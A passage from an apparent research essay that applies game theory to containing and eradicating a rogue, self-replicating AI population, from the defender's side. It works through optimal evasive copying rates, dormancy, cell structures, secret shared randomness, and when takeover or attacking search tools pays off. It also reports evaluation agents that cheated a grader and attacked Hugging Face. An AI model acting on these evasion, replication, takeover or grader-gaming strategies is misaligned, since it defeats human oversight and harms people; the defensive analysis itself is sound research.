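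If the defender needs time to travel between sites, she is playing a *patrolling game*, which Steve Alpern, Alec Morton and Katerina Papadaki introduced in 2011. The attacker picks a site and a time, and the attack fails if the defender visits that site during the attack. Suppose there are twelve sites in a ring, she visits one an hour, and an attack takes long enough for her to make three visits. She can reach at most three sites during the attack, so an attacker who picks a site at random gets caught at most 25% of the time. She can guarantee 25% by walking round the ring from a random starting point. If the twelve sites are instead connected only through a central hub, every second visit is to the hub, and the chance of catching an attack on an outer site drops to 12.5%.

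The defender can improve her chances by slowing the attack. At 100 megabits per second, sending the terabyte of weights from the earlier example would take 22 hours instead of just over two. On the ring, she would visit every site before the transfer finished. Limiting the speed of outgoing connections could therefore help as much as a large increase in patrols, as long as her visits reliably reveal the transfer and the AI cannot send the weights in small pieces from many sites at once.

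### When both sides prefer peace

*Inspector Leadership*, itself a work of inspection theory, questions the zero-sum assumption. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, and in practice the inspected party complies in the vast majority of cases. Even in *FlipIt*, where the players compete for a single machine, each move lowers the mover's own payoff. When the AI stops in response to the announced schedule, the defender gains and the AI loses nothing, because its net payoff was already zero.

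*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) applies the same idea to an AI that people still control. At each step, the AI earns one unit of reward and people shut it down with probability p. It can either cooperate or give up C units of reward to seize power, after which nobody can shut it down. The AI discounts future reward by a factor of γ per step. Cooperation is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and a takeover is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C.

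For γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, cooperation is worth about 50 and a takeover 99 − C. The AI therefore prefers to cooperate only if C, the reward it would lose through a takeover, exceeds about 49 steps' worth. People in the model choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. Saklakov argues that peace can be an equilibrium only if confrontation would leave the AI worse off, because people would otherwise foresee the attack and shut the AI down first. Even then, each side might attack because it expects the other to.

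The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which favours conflict. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, at these values it should try only if its chance of success is above 51%, even if trying uses no resources. Inspections that make a takeover less likely to succeed could therefore prevent conflict without changing the AI's goals.

Inspections that wrongly shut down compliant AIs could encourage violations instead of deterring them. Suppose an inspector looks once every ten steps, and one inspection in ten wrongly leads to the shutdown of a compliant AI. That gives the p of 1% in the example. If only one inspection in a hundred did so, p would be 0.1%, and cooperation would become the better choice at a takeover cost of just over 8 instead of 49. A defender in a zero-sum game might accept many false alarms to catch one more violation, but here each false alarm makes compliance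 less attractive, because the AI has less reason to expect that complying will keep it safe.

A rogue population that defenders want to eradicate has no such expectation. At p = 10%, an AI in Saklakov's model would attempt a free takeover with only a 9% chance of success, because it has little to lose by failing. The zero-sum models therefore probably fit a population already being hunted better than an AI that still has a place under human control. To change this, defenders could offer to let some copies keep running under supervision if the rest surrendered. They would then need inspections to check that no others had stayed hidden, and the AI would need a reason to trust the defenders to keep the bargain.

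## How does hiding limit a population's growth?

Even a population that defenders are already hunting has a reason to limit its own growth, because copying can expose it. Each new copy needs a machine, and either somebody pays for the computing time or the machine's owner loses the use of it. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), language models broke into test servers and installed working copies of a model on them. Each copy of Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available model, ran on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a larger model needed two. The weights also have to be sent to each new machine. Qwen3.6-27B has 27 billion parameters, so at the usual two bytes each, that is about 54 gigabytes per copy.

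In one run, this model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or less than an hour per machine. But Air and colleagues had deliberately given the servers easily exploited weaknesses and no layers of defence, so the run shows how fast copying can go when nobody is trying to stop it.

### Choosing how fast to copy

A simple model of this trade-off makes the removal rate d depend on the copying rate b:

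d = d0 + c·b²

Here d0 is the rate at which defenders find a copy that makes no new ones, and c measures how much copying adds to the risk. Because of the square, doubling the copying rate quadruples the added risk. The population grows at the rate b − d0 − c·b². Raising b a little adds to growth as long as 2cb, the rate at which the risk rises, is below 1. The best copying rate for the evader is therefore b = 1/(2c), and the best growth rate is

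1/(4c) − d0

If d0 exceeds 1/(4c), the population shrinks at every copying rate, and the defender wins. If d0 is smaller, the evader can choose a copying rate at which the population grows. The table uses the invented values d0 = 0.02 per day and c = 2.5 days.

| Copying rate b per day | Removal rate d per day | Growth rate per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
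| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | −0.02 |

The best rate here is 0.2, the copying rate in the earlier examples. A population of 1,000 copies then gains 200 a day and loses 120. At these rates the population doubles in about nine days, although the defender may believe she is winning because she removes so many copies.

An evader with only a few copies may care more about surviving than about growing fast. By the birth–death formula, the line of descent from one copy dies out with probability d/b, which is 60% at b = 0.2. The evader can reduce this to 45% by lowering b to 0.089 per day, but the population then grows by 4.9% a day instead of 8%. The lowest probability it can reach is 2√(c·d0), which is below 1 exactly when d0 is below 1/(4c). So the defender has to pass the same threshold whether the evader aims to survive or to grow fast.

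### Growth the defender has not seen

Suppose the population in the table copies at 0.4 per day. The defender sees it shrink by 2% a day and concludes that her present effort is enough. If the evader then halves its copying rate, the population grows by 8% a day, even though her effort hasn't changed. To win, she has to beat the fastest growth the evader could choose, which may be much higher than the growth she observes.

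She also can't work out the best growth from observations at a single copying rate. If d is 0.12 when b is 0.2, then d0 could be 0.02 and c 2.5, as in the table, or d0 could be 0.1 and c only 0.5. In the second case, the population could grow by 40% a day if it copied five times as fast. She needs observations at two or more copying rates, or a separate estimate of d0. She could estimate d0 by planting harmless test files and timing how long her scans take to find them, provided that real copies are about as easy to recognise as the test files.

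The same problem arises in ordinary computer security when defenders judge a patching rule by how it would have done against past attacks. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) uses game theory to analyze how this test can rank the rules wrongly once attackers respond to them.

The model is especially unfavourable to a defender who only reacts. *Optimal Repair Strategy Against Advanced Persistent Threats Under Time-Varying Networks* (2023) deals with attackers who stay hidden in a network for a long time. Its defenders respond only after they observe an attack, because they have no grounds to deny users access before that. If a quiet copy gives such a defender nothing to observe, d0 is zero and the best growth rate is 1/(4c). A larger c slows this growth but never stops it, so the defender could not eradicate the population without looking for quiet copies.

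### Populations that stop copying

At b = 0, the population shrinks at the rate d0 and c no longer matters, so better detection of copying would not speed the decline. With d0 = 0.02, the formula for copies that don't replicate gives an average of about 374 days to find the last of 1,000 quiet copies.

In the model so far, an evader that wants to last as long as possible would never stop copying completely, because the first few copies add almost no risk. Suppose the defender raises d0 to 0.12, above the threshold of 0.1. A population of 1,000 copies that stops copying then lasts about 62 days, while one that copies at 0.2 per day shrinks by only 2% a day and lasts about 254 days.

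Dormancy can be the best strategy if every new copy carries a fixed risk, for example because each transfer leaves a record. Let a be the average number of existing copies that the population loses for each one it makes, even when it copies slowly. The removal rate becomes d0 + a·b + c·b², and the best growth rate becomes (1 − a)²/(4c) − d0 as long as a is below 1. With the values in the table, a = 0.5 cuts the best growth rate from 8% to 0.5% a day. If a is 1 or more, the population does best to stop copying, because each new copy leads to the loss of at least one existing copy on average.

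A stored copy may also be harder to find than a running one, since it uses no computing time. Suppose the defender finds running copies at d0 = 0.12 per day but stored ones at only 0.005. By going into storage, the population then shrinks by 0.5% a day instead of 2%, and the last of 1,000 copies survives for about four years. Making it too dangerous for copies to run therefore contains the population but also makes it slower to eradicate.

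After a year of searching at that rate, about 160 of the 1,000 copies would remain on average. If the defender stopped there, the remaining copies could start again, but only if a person or another program restarted them. Another program would have to be running to do this, so the defender may find it. If no such program were left, the stored copies would be harmless until a person opened one.

### Malware that changes its pace

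The best copying rate in the simple model is constant over time because the model assumes unlimited hiding places and a defender who reacts instantly. If the defender reacts late, a fast start can be worthwhile even if hiding places are unlimited. One copy replicating at b = 1 per day for five days before the defender reacted would grow to about 148 copies on average. Reaching that number at the 8% growth rate in the table would take 62 days.

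Research on *malware*, software written to do harm, lets the pace change over time. Khouzani and Sarkar, in *Maximum Damage Battery Depletion Attack in Mobile Sensor Networks*, consider malware that spreads between battery-powered devices. It chooses a level of effort u, which combines how far it transmits and how often it looks for new victims. More effort infects more devices, but it drains their batteries and leads the network to install security patches sooner. The number of infected devices grows at the rate

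β·u·S − B(u) − ρ·u

where β measures how easily the malware spreads, S is the fraction of devices it can still infect, B(u) is the rate at which patches remove it and ρ·u is the rate at which batteries run out. This is the growth rate of the simple model, with β·u·S in place of b, except that copying becomes less productive as S falls.

The malware maximises the damage it does by a fixed end time, counting both infected and dead devices. Khouzani and Sarkar assume that each increase in effort adds no more to the chance of detection than the one before. They prove that the best plan then has at most three phases. The malware spreads with full effort (blitz), stops spreading (stealth), then returns to full effort to drain the batteries (slaughter). The last phase disappears if only the damage along the way counts, and not the number of infected and dead devices at the end. That case is closer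 to an AI population, which has little reason to destroy the machines it runs on.

The proof uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard tool for finding the best plan over time. The principle assigns a value to each infected, healthy or dead device based on the damage still to come, and the best effort at each moment maximises the total value. When each increase in effort adds less to detection than the last, medium effort carries much of the risk of full effort but brings less of the gain, so either full effort or none is best.

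In the simple model, c·b² rises more and more steeply as b increases. Khouzani and Sarkar think a flattening curve is more likely in practice, because a defender who has already noticed an attack gains little from further signs of it. A flattening curve would change how a defender should interpret slow growth. If the removal rate were 0.02 + 0.5·√b, a population copying at 0.2 per day would shrink by about 4% a day, but one copying at 1 per day would grow by 48% a day. The evader could then do better by copying faster, and the defender's removal rate would have to exceed the fastest copying rate that the machines and connections allow. Nobody appears to have measured the shape of this curve for AI copies.

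Khouzani and Sarkar have only computed examples for the steeper curve. The phases look similar, but the malware changes its effort gradually instead of all at once. The main theorem also assumes that silent malware is never removed (d0 = 0). They extend the theorem to patches that protect healthy devices even when the malware is silent. For patches that also remove silent malware, they have only computed examples, which show the same phases.

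### Visible and invisible variants

Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015), in *Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*, give the attacker two variants of the same malware. One spreads to every vulnerable machine it contacts, which makes it visible. The other does damage without spreading further and is invisible to the defender. The attacker directly controls a small, fixed group of machines and chooses at each moment which variant, or mixture of the two, they pass on. The attacker's payoff at each moment is f(Z + P) − g(Z), where Z and P are the fractions of machines with the visible and the invisible variant, f is the benefit from infected machines and g is the penalty for visibility.

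Eshghi and colleagues prove that the attacker should spread only the visible variant until a certain time and only the invisible one after that, never both at once, though the switch may come at the very start. The proof requires that each further infected machine adds no more to the benefit than the last, and that each further visible one adds at least as much to the penalty as the last. Mixing the variants is worse because visible copies are worth more early, when they have more time to spread and more vulnerable machines to reach.

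The same structure holds if the attacker's own machines can also silence visible copies that they meet, at least when the penalty is proportional to the number of visible copies. The silencing starts at the switch. Eshghi and colleagues also prove the result for a defender who restricts communication as visible copies become more common. This defender does not plan, but follows a fixed rule that the attacker knows.

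The effect sizes come from simulations with chosen parameters. The attacker typically did about 10% worse with the best constant mixture than with the single switch. When the defender misjudged the number of visible copies by up to 40%, the damage changed by only about 5%. We can infer little about any real network from these numbers, but they suggest that an attacker would not need precise knowledge to benefit from changing its pace.

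In this model, copies are never removed, even visible ones, because the defender has no patches and cannot tell which machines are infected. The model can therefore be used to study how much damage an attacker can do before a deadline, but not how long eradication takes. Eshghi and colleagues leave patching, and the game that would result from it, to later work.

Malware may also slow down for reasons other than hiding. In Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman's *Maximum Damage Malware Attack in Mobile Wireless Networks*, the chance of detection doesn't depend on effort, but each infected device has limited energy. When the malware controls only its energy use and higher effort uses disproportionately more energy, it should use a lot at first and less later. An AI population with a fixed sum of money for computing might do the same. A defender therefore can't tell from a slowdown in copying alone whether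 the population is hiding, short of money or dying out.

### When the defender plans too

In *A Dynamic Game Solution to Malware Attack*, Khouzani, Sarkar and Altman (2011) let both the network and the malware vary their actions over time. The network controls how fast it distributes patches and what share of incoming messages its devices accept. Accepting fewer messages slows the malware but also blocks legitimate messages, because devices can't distinguish infected senders from healthy ones. The malware controls how fast it destroys the devices it has infected. A destroyed device is a loss to the network but can no longer infect others. The game is zero-sum, and the payoff adds the damage from infected and destroyed devices to the burden the defence places on the network.

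Khouzani and colleagues prove that this game has a value, as the small table games do, although each side now chooses a whole schedule. They also prove that, in the best defence, the network patches at the maximum rate until a certain time and then stops. It accepts as few messages as possible until another time, and then returns to normal. The network may skip either measure if its drawbacks are too great.

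The best attack is similarly simple when patches cannot cure infected devices and only the number destroyed by the end counts. The malware destroys nothing until a certain time, then destroys devices as fast as it can. Without these conditions, the attack can be more complicated. In one computed example, the malware started destroying devices at once, paused when the network relaxed its quarantine, infected the devices that had become reachable, and then resumed destroying devices.

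Khouzani and colleagues measured the benefit of planning by comparing the best schedule with the best defence that never changes. They report that the schedule reduced damage by "220% to 270%". Damage cannot fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that the fixed defence led to roughly two to four times as much damage as the schedule. Timing errors mattered much less. Damage rose by less than 9% when devices switched up to two hours early or late in a four-hour game.

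The advice to stop early does not apply to eradication. The game ends at a known time and infected devices do no harm after that, so towards the end the defensive measures are a greater burden than the harm they prevent. The equations also describe fractions of a very large network, and the infected fraction never reaches zero. A defender against a rogue AI population would have to count any copy that survives to the end as a large loss, and might then do best to keep the measures in place throughout.

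The malware in this game also cannot control how visibly it spreads. In the work on visibility, the attacker has that choice, but there is no defender who plans ahead. A closer model of a rogue AI population would need an attacker who chooses how visibly to spread, a defender who plans ahead, and some chance of finding dormant copies.

### What the defender can change

The population cannot grow if 4·c·d0 exceeds 1. In the example with d0 = 0.02 and c = 2.5, this product is 0.2, so the defender has to raise it more than fivefold to stop growth. Raising either c or d0 by a given factor increases the product equally. But only a higher d0 shortens the search for copies that have gone quiet, so detecting copying helps mainly with containment rather than eradication.

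Cloud providers could raise c by metering large amounts of computing more closely and checking who pays for it. The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a provider has a million customers, 100 of whom unknowingly host a copy. If its monitoring flags 10% of the copies and 0.1% of the other customers each day, it produces ten correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Shutting down every flagged account would harm about 100 customers who host no copy for each copy removed, and investigating the accounts first would give the copies more time.

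Gaps in metering can also let a population grow. Suppose metering raises c tenfold, to 25, on nine machines out of ten. Copies on those machines can no longer sustain themselves, since 1/(4c) is now 0.01. But a population that spreads only among the remaining tenth can still grow by 8% a day until it runs out of machines there, so the average value of c is a poor guide to whether the population can grow.

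Scanning idle storage raises d0. If a million machines could hold a copy and a scan of a machine that holds one detects it half the time, a d0 of 0.1 requires 200,000 scans a day. Finding each copy takes more scans as the population shrinks. With 1,000 copies left, the defender needs an average of 2,000 scans to find one, but the last copy takes an average of two million. She would also have to read private files on a large scale, and encryption may still hide a copy.

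A third option is to limit b directly by slowing connections. If the population in the example could copy at no more than 0.05 per day, it would grow by 2.4% a day instead of 8%, and it would shrink if the limit were below about 0.021. The malware models include this measure as quarantine, which also degrades the network for legitimate users. In *Optimal Quarantining of Wireless Malware Through Reception Gain Control*, Khouzani, Altman and Sarkar weigh that loss of performance against the slower spread. Quarantine does not remove dormant copies, so the defender would still need the scans, and would have to continue both even after it no longer saw any sign of the population.

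## Do the copies act as one player or as many?

In the models so far, a single player decides where the copies hide, how fast they multiply and which ones to risk. Real copies would run on separate machines, and each would have to choose its own next step. Whether they still act as one player depends on whether they want the same thing and on what they can tell each other.

Identical copies with one goal can all work out the same mixed strategy without communicating, because they reason the same way from the same facts. If a lone hider's best strategy is to spend three nights in four on home devices, every copy will do so. But each copy draws its own random numbers, so none of them knows where the others went, and sometimes the best plan requires their choices to depend on each other.

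In Lidbetter and Lin's game with two boxes and two hidden objects, a single hider makes the three possible arrangements equally likely. The searcher then needs 2.67 looks on average (two if she guesses the arrangement correctly and three if she doesn't). If the objects are two copies that each toss a coin to choose a box, they end up in different boxes half the time, and a searcher who guesses this arrangement needs only 2.5 looks on average. The copies do better if each goes to the first box with probability 2/3. They are then both in the first box with probability 4/9, in different boxes with probability 4/9 and both in the second with probability 1/9, and the average rises to 2.56 looks. No other pair of independent strategies beats this, so the search is about 4% shorter when the copies can't correlate their choices.

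### Team-maxmin equilibrium

Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller studied the general problem in 1997. A team of players with the same payoff faces one adversary. The members can agree on their mixed strategies beforehand, but each then draws its action independently. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* is a choice of strategies that achieves

max over σ₁, …, σ_k of min over a of u(σ₁, …, σ_k, a)

where u is the team's expected payoff, σ₁ to σ_k are the members' mixed strategies and a is the adversary's action. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), the guarantee holds even if the adversary knows these strategies, and no other equilibrium is better for the team. If the members can communicate enough to coordinate all their actions, the team becomes a single player and gets the value of the ordinary two-player game.

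Copies that can coordinate their random choices can do much better than copies that choose independently. Suppose a defender leaves one of ten entrances to a network unguarded, and three copies succeed only if they all choose it. They succeed 10% of the time if they can agree on a random entrance, but only 0.1% of the time if each picks one at random independently. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, prove that games of this kind have the largest possible gap. For a team of k members with m actions each, correlation can multiply the payoff by up to m^(k−1), which is 100 here.

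A group that has not planned together can do even worse. If all three copies always use the second entrance, the defender leaves a different one open and they never get in. No copy can improve the result by changing only its own choice. Copies that agree on a plan before they separate avoid this problem.

In less extreme games, correlation matters much less. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games of each size with random payoffs and compared correlated with uncorrelated teams. With two members and many actions, correlation raised the payoff by only about 15% on average. The gain was greater in larger teams, but still small with four members.

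The loss is also limited when the adversary can slow the team down but cannot stop it. In *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, Orzech and Rinard (2023) consider agents who travel across a network while interceptors raise the penalty for using some links. In one version, the team incurs each link's penalty once, however many agents use it. If there are ten equal routes, three agents who choose independently use 2.7 different routes on average, so their average penalty is 2.7 times that of three who travel together. With more agents, the ratio can approach ten but never exceeds it. In another version, the team wants its last member to arrive as early as possible. Orzech and Rinard prove that uncorrelated agents can then play optimally by all using the same mixed strategy, so copies are not at a disadvantage for being identical.

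If a population needs only one survivor, its copies hardly need to correlate their choices. When three copies hide independently among ten sites and the defender searches one site, she finds all three only one time in a thousand. Treating the copies as one player is a reasonable approximation for survival, but it may greatly overestimate what copies that don't communicate can do together.

### What messages reveal

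*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can communicate throughout the game, only beforehand, or not at all. One example adds a spy to the game with the entrances. If this fourth copy can see which entrance is open and tell the others, they always succeed. If they can only communicate beforehand, they succeed 10% of the time, and if they can't communicate at all, 0.1% of the time. In random games, though, Celli and Gatti found that the loss from silence was extremely small. They mention stealth as one reason a team might have to stay silent.

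Messages leave traces that a defender can follow. Suppose an intercepted message ruins the whole operation. The copies with the spy should still talk unless the chance of interception is above 90%, because without talking they would succeed only 10% of the time. In a typical random game, where correlation adds 15% to the payoff, silence is better once the chance of interception is above 13%.

AI copies can also easily correlate their choices without sending messages. Before they separate, they can all store the same secret list of random numbers and use the next number each time they need a joint decision. But if the defender captures one copy, she gets the list and can predict which entrance the others will choose, so their chance of success falls from 10% to zero. Copies that draw their numbers independently avoid this risk because they have no shared list.

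A captured copy also exposes the policy that the others follow. This doesn't hurt them if the policy is a minimax or team-maxmin strategy in a game the defender already understands, since what such a strategy guarantees holds even against an opponent who knows its probabilities. But the population may rely on something she doesn't know, such as a hiding place missing from her list. She could run the captured copy thousands of times in simulated situations, record where it goes, and use what she learns against every other copy. If 1,000 hiders had different policies, she would have to capture and study far more of them.

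Coordination carries these risks but allows division of labour. One copy can rent machines for ten others, so that only one has to deal with the provider, but its account then leads to all ten. A coordinated population can also sacrifice some of its copies, as when it sends one on each night of the two-night inspection game. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival might refuse to go.

### Separate cells

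Copies could protect themselves from shared weaknesses by becoming different from each other. In the online discussion of *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024), one commenter argued that roughly human-level rogue AIs might be hard to shut down completely, even if the whole world tried. They could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with enough labour to work out its own security. The commenter compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

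A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose there are 100 cells and the defender has a 90% chance of breaking each security design, independently of the others. Breaking a design exposes every cell that uses it.

| Different designs among 100 cells | Chance that every cell falls | Average number of surviving cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 |

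Using different designs doesn't save any more cells on average, but it makes eradication almost impossible. This result depends on the designs failing independently, which is doubtful if copies of one model invent all of them, because the copies may repeat the same mistakes. If the defender had a 20% chance of finding a flaw common to all the cells, the chance of eradication would be at least 20% however many designs there were.

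Another participant replied that the more labour the agents have, the easier they are to detect and shut down. The participant said it might be hard to stop the crimes that bring in money, but it should be relatively easy to stop the agents from paying for computing. Others doubted this. The defender of the cells argument suggested that rogue AIs could hire people to buy hardware in shops or set up fake start-ups, and someone said they had just rented three servers, each with eight high-end graphics processors, without an identity check.

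Critics also pointed out that rogue AIs would have far less computing power than the leading laboratories and would struggle to keep up. Governments that could coordinate a major slowdown of AI development could probably also severely restrict rogue agents. The commenter who proposed the cells largely accepted that the world could limit their scale, and did not claim that they would control even 5% of all graphics processors. Both sides could be right, because these objections are mostly about containment and the cells argument is about eradication.

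Large models would be harder to divide into many cells because each copy needs more hardware. By a rough estimate in the same discussion, a model with ten terabytes of weights would need 20 servers with eight processors each, so a hundred such cells would need 16,000 processors. The smaller model that Air and colleagues tested needed only one processor per copy.

### Copies that compete

Copies may also want different things. Each might try to get more machines or money for itself, even if this puts the others at risk. The earlier model of copying and exposure, with d0 = 0.02 and c = 2.5, shows how this could help the defender. Suppose any copying puts her on alert against the whole population, so that the removal rate depends on the average copying rate. A population that acts as one player copies at 0.2 per day and grows by 8% a day. If one copy replicates at 0.4 while the rest stay at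 0.2, all face the same removal rate of 0.12, so its lineage grows by 28% a day and soon outnumbers the others. Once nearly every copy replicates at 0.4, the removal rate is 0.42 and the population shrinks by 2% a day.

The conflict disappears if each copy's activity exposes only that copy, because 0.2 is then the best rate for the individual copy too. A defender facing competing copies should therefore prefer alarms that trigger a wider search, not just the removal of the copy that set them off.

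Selection also works against self-sacrifice. Suppose 990 of 1,000 copies act as decoys, which raises their removal rate by 0.02 per day and protects all 1,000 equally. The ten that refuse and their descendants would make up half the population after about 230 days. This happens only if descendants inherit the difference. Exact copies of a program do not differ, and a careful population could check each new copy against the original, but differences might still arise through stored memories, edited instructions or further training. Similarly, the cells of a body share nearly all their genes and sacrifice themselves for the whole, but cancer can develop when some stop doing so.

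### A crowd of agents as a mean field

A population may also consist of agents that have separate aims but react to the same information. Drivers deciding when to leave for work, for example, care how many cars will be on the road but not who is in them. *Mean field* theory, which comes from physics, simplifies such problems by replacing everyone else with their average effect. In a *mean field game*, each agent chooses its best response to a prediction of how the crowd will behave over time, and an equilibrium is a prediction that comes true when every agent responds to it. To look for one, a computer can start with a guess, work out the agents' responses, use the resulting crowd behaviour as the next guess, and repeat until the prediction stops changing.

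*Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) applies this method to an incident in July 2026. About 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation used an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents could already produce correct answers by cheating. Graber attributes the attack to their belief that the grader might check how they had obtained those answers.

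Each agent in the model has a deadline. Until then, it can wait or begin an irreversible attack, so it faces an *optimal stopping problem*, a choice of the best moment to act. The agent believes the grader will check with probability π. If it waits until the deadline, it expects to pass with probability 1 − π, unless the attackers have found a general way to fool the grader by then. An attacker can also tamper with the evidence in its own case, succeeding at rate ψ, but it expects to be caught at rate η and then to fail.

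Tampering helps only if the grader checks. Being caught costs the agent something only if the grader doesn't, since it would otherwise have failed anyway. At any moment, attacking is therefore worth the risk only if

π·(ψ + ε·a·M) > (1 − π)·η

Here M is the share of the agents that are on the board at that moment, a measures how quickly attackers find a method that works for everyone, and ε is the weight an agent gives to the benefit for others. If M̄ is the highest value that M reaches, solving for π gives the threshold

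π** = η / (η + ψ + ε·a·M̄)

Graber proves that no agent attacks if π is at or below this threshold. For example, if agents care only about themselves (ε = 0), ψ is 0.02 per hour and η is 0.01 per hour, the threshold is 1/3, and every agent attacks at some point if π is above it. Doubling the perceived risk of being caught raises the threshold to 1/2. If agents cannot tamper with the evidence but see some risk in attacking, they never attack unless they are certain that the grader checks.

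Graber therefore recommends putting the evidence out of the agents' reach. Telling them that nobody checks would also prevent the attack, but it would defeat the purpose of the evaluation. A more credible check makes the attack more attractive if the agents can still reach the evidence.

Graber tested the model against six features of the record, including the share of agents that attacked, the hour when most of them joined and a long earlier period in which a stable minority attacked. The basic model matched the share and the hour but missed the other four. Its overall error was 0.054, higher than the 0.043 for a plain S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers. Graber then let the attackers' own efforts produce the discoveries that made attacking easier. This did not solve the problem, because agents that expected a discovery waited for others to make it.

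The fit improved greatly when Graber entered six discoveries at the times they happened and let beliefs differ between agents. The error fell to 0.020 at best, and some settings matched five of the six features at once. A version in which the agents did not affect each other also matched five, with an error of 0.021. It put the share of agents attacking late in the episode at 83%, compared with 92% in the record. So different beliefs and public news can explain most of the participation without interaction between agents. The evidence is weaker than these errors suggest, because this model was given the timing of the discoveries and the basic model was not. Graber also calls the region of good fits narrow, since only 21 of the 1,296 settings tried with varied beliefs beat the S-shaped curve.

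About a dozen agents made the discoveries, and some of them assigned work to others. Around a hundred more reproduced the discoveries and prepared them for general use, and roughly 700 used the results to attack. Graber's model describes only the last group. A model of the whole episode would need a few major players whose discoveries change the choices of a large crowd, which Graber leaves to future work.

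This suggests that a defender may gain more by finding a few coordinators than by finding hundreds of followers, although other copies might take over the coordinators' role. The record is inconclusive because the eleven most important coordinators all stopped at about the time the board went quiet, but an unexplained outside process probably killed hundreds of other agents around then too.

Graber acknowledges other limits. Nobody measured the agents' beliefs or how much risk they saw, and Graber chose the model's distribution of beliefs, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, for convenience. Attacks are irreversible in the model, but 4% of the attackers stopped. Graber has not proved that an equilibrium always exists or that there is only one. The published data also don't show which agents received assignments from coordinators, so Graber could not test whether those agents attacked earlier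 than similar agents without assignments. If they did, coordinators were partly directing even the crowd. Graber claims only that one worked example shows the method is feasible.

The agents in the incident were also trying to pass tests, and nobody was hunting them at the time. To apply the threshold to a rogue population, one could let π be the chance that a copy which stays quiet will be deleted, and let the attack be an attempt to disable the defender's search tools. With ψ = 0.02 per hour, a copy that puts its chance of deletion at 1/3 holds back if the perceived risk of being caught is at least 0.01 per hour. At a 90% chance of deletion, the perceived risk would have to be 18 times higher to deter it. By this analogy, a more intensive hunt gives the copies more reason to attack the search tools, so the defender should make sure the copies cannot reach those tools before intensifying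 the hunt.

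## What if the evader is cleverer than the defender?

A copy that wants to disable the defender's search tools has to choose which one to attack, and she has to choose which ones to guard. *Security games* model both choices. The defender has a few guards for a larger number of targets, and she covers target t with probability x_t. The attacker studies these probabilities and then strikes one target. If nobody is guarding it, the attacker gains a reward R_t. Otherwise it suffers a penalty P_t, which is a negative number. Its expected payoff at target t is therefore

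U_t = (1 − x_t)·R_t + x_t·P_t

The defender has her own rewards and penalties. She chooses the coverage that gives her the best result once the attacker responds to it.

Milind Tambe's research group built the best-known systems based on this model, including ARMOR, which Los Angeles airport began using in 2007, and IRIS, which the air marshals began using in 2009. An and Tambe's *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* describes these and several others. PROTECT has planned Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since 2011 and has since spread to New York and other ports. PAWS predicts where poachers will strike in wildlife reserves and plans the rangers' routes.

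In *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), Sinha, Fang and colleagues count these systems among the most successful practical uses of game theory, though some of these researchers helped build them. The evidence on crime and terrorism is thin because attacks are rare. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), the airport police seized significantly more guns and drugs after they started using ARMOR, and they kept using it for ten years. But seizures can rise for many reasons, and they don't show whether anyone called off an attack. In a two-day trial on the Los Angeles Metro, two pairs of officers patrolled for two hours each day, issuing five citations and making two arrests. That is too little data to tell whether they did better than on an ordinary patrol.

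An and Tambe distinguish three types of attacker. Terrorists plan carefully, and a single attack ends the game. Poachers strike repeatedly but plan less, and thieves on trains take whatever opportunity they see. A rogue AI population might plan as carefully as the terrorists and strike as often as the poachers, a combination none of the three types covers.

### Attackers who make mistakes

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) point out in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategies Against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that most deployed systems assumed perfectly rational attackers. They saw this as a possible weakness, because people make mistakes that a defender might be able to exploit.

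The usual model of such mistakes is *quantal response*. The attacker chooses target t with probability

q_t = e^(λ·U_t) / (sum of e^(λ·U_s) over all targets s)

so better targets are more likely, but not certain. The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0 it chooses completely at random, and as λ grows it comes closer and closer to always choosing the best target.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested such models on 547 people who played 11,102 games. The basic game had eight targets, like the terminals at Los Angeles airport, and three guards. Players saw the rewards, the penalties and the chance of meeting a guard, then picked a target. Most were paid online workers, but 27 were serving or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Estimated from their choices, λ was 0.77 for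 the workers and 0.91 for the experts. If one target is worth a point more than another, on a scale from −10 to 10, the model predicts that workers will choose it about 2.2 times as often as the other, and experts about 2.5 times as often.

Quantal response still assumes that people calculate expected payoffs correctly before they err. Nguyen and colleagues replaced U_t with a simple weighted sum,

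w₁·x_t + w₂·R_t + w₃·P_t

and called the result *subjective utility quantal response*. From the choices of 33 people, they estimated the weights as −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. A rise of ten percentage points in coverage therefore put people off about as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. The new model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 of 100 test games, compared with eight for ordinary quantal response.

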